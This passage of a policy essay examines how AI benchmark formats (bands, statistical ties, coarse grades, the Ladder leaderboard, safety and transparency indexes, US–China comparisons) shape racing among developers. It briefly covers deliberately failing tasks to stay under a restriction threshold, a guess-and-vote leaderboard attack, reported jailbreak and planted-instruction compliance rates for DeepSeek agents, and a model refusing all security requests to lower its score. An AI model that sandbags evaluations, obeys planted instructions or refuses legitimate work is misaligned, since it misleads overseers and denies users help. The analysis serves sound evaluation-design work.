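Bands of 25 points would therefore remove almost all the pressure on A and B to gain another point. In a ranked list, one more point is worth $840,000 to B. If reaching a higher band is also worth $10 million, the same point is worth less than $10,000, even counting B's small risk of slipping below 50. But a developer at 74 would gain about $1.26 million from another point, more than it would gain if it were tied for first place in a ranked list. A point matters more near a fixed threshold because luck affects only the developer's own score, while in a tie it affects both developers' scores. A noisier test would reduce the pressure on developers closest to a threshold but extend it to developers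 further away.

Wider bands make one more point less likely to move a developer up a band, but they may also make readers care more about the difference between bands. Averaged over every position in a band, the chance of moving up is one divided by the band's width, or 4% with 25-point bands and 10% with ten-point bands. But if buyers paid a fixed amount for each point of ability, moving up one 25-point band would be worth 25 times that amount, and the average pressure to gain a point would be the same as with exact scores. Bands reduce that average only by removing the extra reward for rank itself.

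Developers also have the strongest incentive to lower a system's score on purpose when it is near an edge. If the government restricts any system that scores 50 or more, a system with a true ability of 51 has a 63% chance of being restricted. Its developer could cut that chance to 37% by making it deliberately fail two more tasks. The government needs an edge at 50 more than anywhere else, but developers also have the most reason to manipulate scores there.

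### Statistical ties

A tie rule uses measurement error instead of round numbers to decide which gaps to show. Fronset's *When Is a Benchmark Lead Real?* applies one to results from November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of 34 models at writing promotional messages with a score of 8.73, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked third with 8.69. Both scores had a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so Fronset treats them as one result. In another task, 0.08 points separated first place from fifth. Fronset benefits when customers regard the top models as interchangeable, because it sells a service that picks the cheapest adequate model for a job, but the margins of error support treating the two Claude scores as tied.

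Checking whether two systems' error ranges overlap is a cautious way to test whether their scores differ. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the 95% ranges overlap until the gap reaches 11.8 points. A direct test of the difference would find a gap of 8.3 points significant, or 5.9 points if it compared the systems task by task and their results had a correlation of 0.5. The overlap rule therefore hides some real gaps as well as doubtful ones. This is a drawback for buyers, but it may suit an evaluator that wants to discourage racing.

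Ties also don't divide systems into separate groups. By the overlap rule, a system scoring 62 ties with one scoring 55, which ties with one scoring 48, but the first system is clearly better than the third. Chatbot Arena has handled this by giving each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose whole error range lies above its own. The systems at 62 and 55 would share first place, and the one at 48 would come second.

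Under this rule, B has only about a 1% chance of appearing behind A, and one more point changes that chance by 0.7 percentage points instead of 8.4. The pressure moves to developers about 12 points behind the leader, near the cutoff for sharing first place. Unlike the cutoff of a fixed band, this one rises when the leader improves, so a developer can lose its share of first place without getting any worse. Ties also become less common as tests grow. Using four times as many tasks would halve the margins of error, and two systems 5.9 points apart would then no longer tie.

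### When coarse grades increase effort

Hiding exact scores can make people work harder. *Grading Exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2009) finds that when students care mainly about their class rank, letter grades often motivate them better than exact marks. When students differ widely in ability, the best fixed grading scale is always coarse and awards fewer A grades than there are top students.

For example, suppose two of the institute's developers, A and C, care only about which of them looks better, luck plays no part, and extra effort adds 5 points. A scores 62 without extra effort and 67 with it, while C scores 41 or 46. If the institute publishes exact scores, A leads whatever either developer does, so neither has any reason to make the effort. If it publishes only whether a system is "advanced," meaning 65 or higher, then without extra effort A gets the same label as C and loses its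 visible lead, so A works harder.

A coarse format is most likely to reduce effort when the leading developers have similar scores and are far from a threshold. Suppose developer A scores 62, developer B scores 60, and extra effort could raise either score by 5 points. They would compete if exact scores were published. But if only labels were published and the "advanced" label started at 75, neither could reach it, so neither would make the extra effort.

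Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, models contests with more than two contestants, each of whom knows only their own ability. The value of a grade depends on what outsiders can infer from it about the contestant's ability. A bigger reward for first place makes every contestant work harder. A bigger reward for a middle place encourages weaker contestants to try for it but makes stronger ones more willing to settle for less than first, so its effect on average effort depends on how many strong contestants there are.

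The grading scheme that produces the most effort in Goel's model always singles out the best performer. It may rank some or all of the others, or put them in one or two broad grades. Goel proves that moving some of the value of first place to any other place reduces average effort. Giving the top two contestants the same grade does this if they split the combined value of first and second place equally. An evaluator that wants to slow a race should therefore start by merging the top places. Merging only the lower ones could increase or reduce effort. Goel's contestants can't cut precautions, though, so less effort in the model doesn't necessarily mean safer development.

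### Coarse grades and voluntary testing

Coarse grades can also persuade more developers to take part in testing. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) ask why so many non-profit certifiers measure quality exactly but publish only "pass." They found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in wealthy countries used exact grades or more than a few levels. By contrast, all five mandatory labels for which they had data were exact or finely graded.

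Their explanation is that a mediocre company won't pay for a test that would reveal it to be mediocre, but it will pay for one that gives it the same pass as better companies. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, applying costs a company 0.4 on the same scale, and customers value each company at its expected quality. With exact grades, only companies above 0.8 apply, and customers value the rest at their average, 0.4. With a pass mark of 0.5, every company above it applies, because customers value a company at 0.75 with a pass and 0.25 without one, a gain of 0.5 that exceeds the cost of applying. Half of all companies take part instead of a fifth, and the average squared error in customers' estimates falls from 0.043 to 0.021.

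In this example, the error falls further, to 0.011, if the certifier gives a plain pass to companies between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores to those above. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this mixed format an honors scheme. For AI, it would give the public the most information but bring back exact comparisons among the leading developers, where they are most likely to cause racing.

UK AISI relies on developers to volunteer their unreleased models, and more developers might do so if it published only a pass or a band. This reason doesn't apply to released models, which evaluators can test without permission. Harbaugh and Rasmusen similarly expect detailed scores from product reviewers, who don't need a manufacturer's consent.

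### What happened to colleges and medical students

A cutoff can affect readers even when they can see the exact ranks. Meyer and colleagues found that applications dropped by 2% to 6% just outside the *U.S. News* top 50. National universities ranked from 51 to 100 received an average of 18,841 applications, so the drop amounts to roughly 380 to 1,130. Luca and Smith estimate an effect of about 1% per place, which would make the drop at the cutoff equal to that of two to six ordinary places. Meyer and colleagues also tested other points in the ranking where they expected no effect, and found none. They calculate that the cutoff may have led thousands of students to enroll at lower-ranked colleges over ten years.

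American medicine provides a test of removing exact scores altogether. Hospitals used the three-digit score on Step 1, the first part of the medical licensing exam, to choose applicants for specialist training. On January 26, 2022, the exam's organizers switched Step 1 to pass/fail to reduce the emphasis that others placed on its scores. They kept exact scores for a later part, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, according to USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021).

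Hospitals expected to use Step 2 instead. In a survey before the change, *Effect of Change in USMLE Step 1 Grading on Orthopaedic Surgery Applicants*, 19 of 53 program directors required a Step 2 score before offering an interview, and 43 expected to require one afterward. In *Perspectives of Dermatology Program Directors on the Impact of Step 1 Pass/Fail*, 40.9% of directors had put Step 1 among their three most important criteria before the change, and a similar share, 38.1%, put Step 2 there after it. Those percentages appear to come from only 21 or 22 people.

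The evidence from actual admissions is less clear. *Tipping the Scales* (Bird, Godbe and colleagues, 2025) examined 330 applications for training in plastic surgery. Among the 193 applicants with a pass/fail result, Step 2 scores did not predict who got a place. Strong letters of recommendation, membership of an honor society and a degree from one of the top 40 medical schools in the *U.S. News* ranking did. Graduates of those schools had about three times the odds of getting a place. Hiding the exact score may therefore have led programs to give more weight to the *U.S. News* ranking.

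Bird and colleagues compared these applicants with 137 who still had exact Step 1 scores, for whom both exams mattered. But the two groups differed in other ways, and about two-thirds of those with exact scores had taken a year out for research, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. All the applications also went to one hospital. A review by Khorsand Askari, Wunderly and Shabpiray (2026), *Pass/Fail Grading and United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Step 1 Reform*, concludes that emphasis has moved to Step 2 and to grades for work with patients, which are less consistent between schools.

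Some students may have studied less once points above the pass mark stopped counting. *Assessing the Impact of USMLE Step 1 Going Pass-Fail* reports that the pass rate among students at American MD schools fell from 95% in 2021 to 91% in 2022, and the overall rate fell from 88% to 82%. In the contest model, people who think they are safely above the threshold make less effort, and some students may have misjudged how safe they were. But *Exploring the usage of learning resources by medical students* reports that the pass mark also rose from 194 to 196, which would have lowered the pass rate by itself.

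Other publishers have moved both toward and away from coarse grades. *U.S. News* replaced its numbered ranks for medical schools with four tiers in 2024, after Harvard and several other leading schools had stopped supplying data. This ended the contest for a numbered first place, though schools near the bottom of a tier now had more to lose from a small drop in score. New York City dropped the A-to-F grades for its public schools in 2014 because officials thought a single letter couldn't capture a school's qualities. It published more detailed reports instead, which removed the cutoffs between letter grades but gave parents more to read.

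If AI developers behave like medical applicants, some of the competition will move from a leaderboard that drops exact scores to others that still publish them. Buyers may also rely more on a developer's reputation, which would help well-known companies whether or not their models are better.

### Safety grades for chatbots

MLCommons, the organization behind the MLPerf speed tests, introduced letter-style grades for chatbots in December 2024. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a system gives an unacceptable answer to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. AILuminate tests safety, but the same format could work for capability tests. Peter Mattson of MLCommons said in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the aim was grades "that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with," though he wasn't describing a way to reduce racing.

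The grades compare each system with a reference built from the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives the cut-offs. The last column below shows what the cut-offs would mean if the reference gave unacceptable answers 4% of the time.

| Grade | Unacceptable answers | With a reference rate of 4% |
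|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 12% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 6% to 12% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 2% to 6% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 0.1% to 2% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Less than 0.1% |

In this example, a developer whose system fails 2.1% of the time has a strong reason to improve it slightly and reach Very Good. A developer at 1.9% would have to cut failures by about 95% to reach the next grade, so the grades give it little reason to make a smaller improvement. This is a drawback for a safety test, because the public would benefit if failures fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. On a test of hazardous skills, a wide top band would help, because developers would get no credit for making a dangerous system more dangerous.

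Most of the cut-offs also depend on other companies' models, and only the one for Excellent is fixed. If a later version used a reference that failed only 2% of the time, the system at 1.9% would drop from Very Good to Good even though it hadn't changed. To avoid this kind of contest, an evaluator could define every grade by a fixed level of ability or risk. Dubey and Geanakoplos also find that fixed scales motivate students better than grading on a curve, so switching to a fixed scale wouldn't necessarily reduce effort.

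A developer can get around a coarse grade by announcing the exact score behind it. MLCommons limits this through its advertising rules for AILuminate. They let a company link to its published result, or state its overall grade along with the language, the benchmark version and the date it looked up the result.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that ignores small improvements. They wanted to stop contestants on sites like Kaggle from using the leaderboard to work out hidden test answers.

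"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" describes an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. A cheat submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote among them. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, and the vote matches them more often still. The cheat climbs the leaderboard but would get only about half of any new questions right. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the false gain. Rounding the scores does little on its own to prevent this. With 4,000 questions, the attack works even if the site rounds scores to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

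The Ladder gives away much less information. With a minimum step of 3 points, it works like this:

1. The organizer keeps a record of a team's best published score, say 60.
2. When the team submits a new entry, the organizer scores it privately on the hidden questions.
3. If the new score is more than 3 points above the published best, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of 3 and publishes it as the new best.
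4. Otherwise the organizer publishes the old score again.

If a team's published score is 60, an entry that scores 62 leaves it unchanged, while one that scores 64 raises it to 63. The published score can rise only about 33 times between 0 and 100, and from every other reply the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough. The attack produces very little false gain because random guesses rarely beat the previous best by a clear margin.

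Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the old one question by question and requires a gain larger than one standard error of the difference. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The final rankings hardly changed, and most of the changes were meaningless, since only two of the other nine entries in the public top ten were significantly different from the leader. The contest had little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm under those conditions. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from a simulated attack.

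A team weakens the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If each of Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena had counted as a separate account, a Ladder leaderboard would have needed 27 times as many questions. An AI leaderboard should therefore keep one record per developer, not one per model.

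A Ladder gives developers no credit for small gains, which could affect racing. On SWE-bench Verified, a minimum step of 0.9 points would have skipped the seven smallest record rises of 2025 or merged them into larger ones. Developers would have less reason to rush out a slightly better model, though a developer just short of the next step would have more reason to hurry. The basic version compares each developer only with its own past results, so the published scores would still rank developers.

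Blum and Hardt's other version keeps a record for each place in the ranking, and a newcomer takes a place only by beating its holder by the minimum step. First place would change hands less often, but the developer that releases first would have an advantage. Ignoring rounding, if A released first with a score of 62, B would need more than 65 to replace it, and a score of 64 would leave B in second place. If B had released first with its 64, it would have kept the lead. An ordinary leaderboard would put B first in either case, so this version gives both developers a new reason to release early. Giving them joint first place would avoid that.

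## Ranking developers on safety and transparency

An evaluator that wants less racing can also keep naming and ranking developers, but rank them on safety and transparency. If customers, recruits and journalists rewarded the most careful developer, competition might lead developers to take precautions instead of hurrying as they do now. Two existing rankings of AI companies work roughly this way. One is based on what companies disclose, and the other on how they manage risk.

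### Three editions of the Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots. In each edition, a company earns one point for every yes on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it has made public, such as how much data it trained its main model on or which outsiders tested the model for risks. Two researchers score every answer independently, and the company can respond before publication.

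In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hopes that comparing companies with their competitors "will motivate them to improve their transparency." The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. But Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the method changed each time. In 2023 the team collected public information itself. In 2024 it kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. In 2025 it left only nine of the 100 questions unchanged.

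| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 came from scoring different companies. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores averaged about 22. The eight companies in the table fell by an average of only 6 points. Of those eight, IBM and Writer rose by 31 and 16 points, while the other six fell by an average of 15.5.

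Tougher questions explain some of those falls. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in vague terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, when the team wrote the other six reports. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. Some of that gap comes from the method, because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report. But on six questions where only already public information could earn the point, the companies that submitted reports still averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the rest. The companies that didn't submit reports therefore seem to have been less open, though by less than their total scores suggest.

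The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer whose score rose from 25 to 66 over the three editions, stopped disclosing how much data it used. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's main model in 2024, but its main model in 2025 was not open for download.

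In the 2024 edition of the index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. This shows that companies can disclose more because of an index, but not that the ranking was the reason. The team also asked each company directly, sent it a form, and discussed its answers by email and in meetings. Companies might have disclosed as much if the team had done all this without publishing a ranking.

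The companies closest to the AI frontier have not competed for first place. The top three in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know how a supplier built its model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Competition may even lead companies to keep some information secret. According to the 2025 report, Anthropic declined to answer 27 questions to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property," and Google worried that figures for its computing power would help rivals.

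### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has graded companies on safety since 2024. In the first edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies got a D+ or worse, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The post quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody."

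The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute collected public documents, safety test results and answers to a company survey, and sorted them into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. They graded against fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

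Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades make some gaps look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and got a C. If all seven experts graded every area and the areas counted equally, one expert raising OpenAI's grade by one full letter in one area would have added 1/42, or 0.024, to its score, about what it needed for a C+.

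Compared with December 2025, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same, while Mistral was graded for the first time. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Since the experts chose their own weights, some of these changes may reflect the experts' judgment instead of the companies' conduct. In its summary, the institute links the fuller frameworks that several companies published to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, which seem a stronger motive than the grades. It doesn't credit the grades with any company's improvement.

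The clearest change in conduct since the previous edition was that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop development if their models came close to certain danger levels. In some cases they made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The index has had four editions since 2024 and didn't prevent this retreat. The retreat might have been worse without the index, but there is no comparison group of ungraded AI companies to test that.

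### Can a safety ranking start a race to the top?

Tegmark argued in an interview republished by Magzter that unregulated AI companies are in a "race to the bottom" because they lack incentives to put safety first. Supporters of safety rankings hope to supply that incentive and start a "race to the top." Public reporting apparently had this kind of effect on Wisconsin's hospitals.

Armstrong and colleagues' race model can be extended to show what the hope depends on. There, a leader with a gap *d* keeps its safety *s* at *d*/*e*, where *e* is enmity, so that the second team won't overtake. Now suppose that topping a safety ranking is worth *b* to a team, whoever wins the race and whether or not the AI works. If the ranking measures real precautions, the second team can top it by staying behind and being careful, but loses that prize if it cuts precautions to overtake. Overtaking then pays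 only if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s* + *b*,

so the leader can safely raise its safety to (*d* + *b*)/*e*. The effect changes if the ranking measures something else:

| What the safety ranking rewards | Leader's safety | With *d* = 0.1, *e* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | *d*/*e* | 0.2 |
| Real precautions | (*d* + *b*)/*e* | 0.4 |
| Documents that either team can write | *d*/*e* | 0.2 |
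| Being ahead in capability | (*d* − *b*)/*e* | 0 |

In the third row, the second team gets the prize whether or not it overtakes, so the prize doesn't affect its choice. In the last row, overtaking wins both prizes, so the safety ranking makes the race more dangerous than having no ranking.

The Transparency Index is designed to measure disclosure, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a poor practice. Companies also learn what a good answer looks like. The 2025 team supplied sample answers, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format. The average score rose by nearly 10 points during the weeks when companies could respond to their draft scores, mostly because they clarified or added to what they had written. The Safety Index's experts raised the same problem, finding that safety frameworks had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits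 or a clear statement of who decides.

One argument for the rankings is that a broken promise is easier to spot when it was made in writing. The experts could accuse four companies of weakening their pledges only because the companies had published earlier versions. This benefit depends on somebody penalizing the company afterward, and Anthropic kept both its C+ and first place after weakening its pledge.

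The three companies with the highest safety grades also held the top three places in Vals AI's capability table in October. If safety grades and capability were unrelated, the chance of the same three out of nine companies leading both rankings would be 1 in 84. One possible reason for the overlap is that a rich developer can afford both a better model and a larger safety team. Another is that more capable models may do better on safety tests simply because they understand instructions better, in which case a developer could raise its safety score by building a stronger model.

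However, capability can't fully explain the scores. Leading developers got only middling scores on the Transparency Index, and xAI got an F on safety despite building large models. Most of the Safety Index also concerns the company rather than the model. An evaluator could further reduce the influence of capability by comparing only systems of similar ability, or by checking whether safety scores still differ after controlling for capability.

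A developer with the best grade may feel entitled to release faster, or customers and regulators may ask it fewer questions. A rank is especially easy to misuse in this way because a developer can rank high even when every developer is careless. In existential safety, the institute's term for plans to keep control of very powerful AI, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first with a D+. OpenAI's safety framework already uses a relative standard of this kind in its clause about staying more protective than a careless rival.

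Fixed grades partly address the problem with rankings, because a C+ is harder to boast about than first place. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, says the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. There is no direct evidence on whether a good grade speeds up releases. If developers published how long they tested their models, researchers could compare those times before and after each edition of the index.

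### When the ranking is by country

Evaluators can redirect competition by changing what they measure or which developers they compare. The US government's testing center, CAISI, now regularly compares Chinese models with American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and CAISI's tasks include assessing "the state of international AI competition."

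NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It reported that DeepSeek's models trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

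CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, it estimated one ability level for each model from its results on many tasks, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looked up when American models had been at V4 Pro's level.

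Other ways of presenting the gap make it look much smaller. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. On one mathematics test in CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, while on a private programming test they scored 44% and 78%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. CAISI had the better method, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and some of them were private. But a politician would think the race much closer after reading "3 percent" than after reading "eight months".

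### How officials used the comparisons

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described CAISI's September 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates." He concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and promised continued American leadership. The report therefore served partly as an advertisement for American companies, whose models CAISI also tests.

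The reaction was more worrying when China seemed to close the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, beat the leading American models on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American developers and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The next day David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, pointed out that a Chinese model had topped that leaderboard for the first time and called it "concerning." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he used the result to argue for a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

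This is unusually direct evidence that a change in rank can become an argument for fewer precautions. Sacks already favored light regulation, so the leaderboard probably gave him a new argument and didn't change his mind. It also covered only the part of programming that deals with what a website's users see. A week later, the British and American institutes published their cyber results for the same model, Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

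Those results don't seem to have ended the talk of a race. On July 29, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Lutnick about "alarming gaps" exposed by Chinese progress and what the United States must do to stay ahead. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommended building an "American Alternative," finding out where Chinese models are already in use, and sharing information about threats. National comparisons can evidently support precautions too, although these are aimed at the other country's models.

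National framing adds a rivalry between states to the one between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete for the same customers, but each can now say that any rule slowing it down helps China. In the race model, if a leader is ahead by 0.1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut its safety from 0.2 to 0.11. A wide lead leaves more room for caution, and CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead could have been used to argue for it, but Lutnick used the earlier report to celebrate.

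An evaluator could group the same results by whether a model can be downloaded instead of by its developer's country. For cyberattacks, whether anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards often matters more than where the developer is based. The Kimi K3 assessment partly did this by comparing the model with GLM-5.2, previously the downloadable model with the strongest cyber skills. Governments reading a table grouped this way would still learn of the risk from Kimi K3 but would have less reason to think about national prestige.

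### Showing capability and safeguards together

CAISI's first DeepSeek report was also an early example of publishing capability and safeguard results together. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. A less capable model can help criminals more often if its safeguards are weaker. If it could do only half as many harmful tasks as another model but complied with 94% of requests instead of 8%, it would help a criminal almost six times as often.

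The format has not become standard. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not resistance to misuse. In August 2026, Democratic congressman Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing results on models' ability to manipulate their outputs (Khanna, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment covered both capability and resistance to misuse, but unevenly. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so readers couldn't see how much those safeguards would have prevented.

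A complete version would test every system both ways. For the institute's three developers, with invented figures for the last column, it might look like this:

| System | Above 50 with safeguards off? | Score with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30 |
| B | Yes | 8 |
| C | No | 41 |

A and B are level in the middle column, so the table doesn't show A's 2-point lead in hazardous skill. Lower is better in the last column, where A can catch up with B only by improving its safeguards. C is the least capable system, but it gives an ordinary criminal the most help because its safeguards do nothing. The institute should publish the score that remains after safeguards rather than the size of the reduction, since a developer could increase the reduction by making the underlying system more dangerous.

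A developer could still lower its score in the last column by having its model refuse every request that mentions security, including those from people defending their own networks. The institute would need to check that legitimate requests still work. If C's developer let anyone download its model, users could remove safeguards added later. For a downloadable system, the fairest number to print in the last column is the score with safeguards off.
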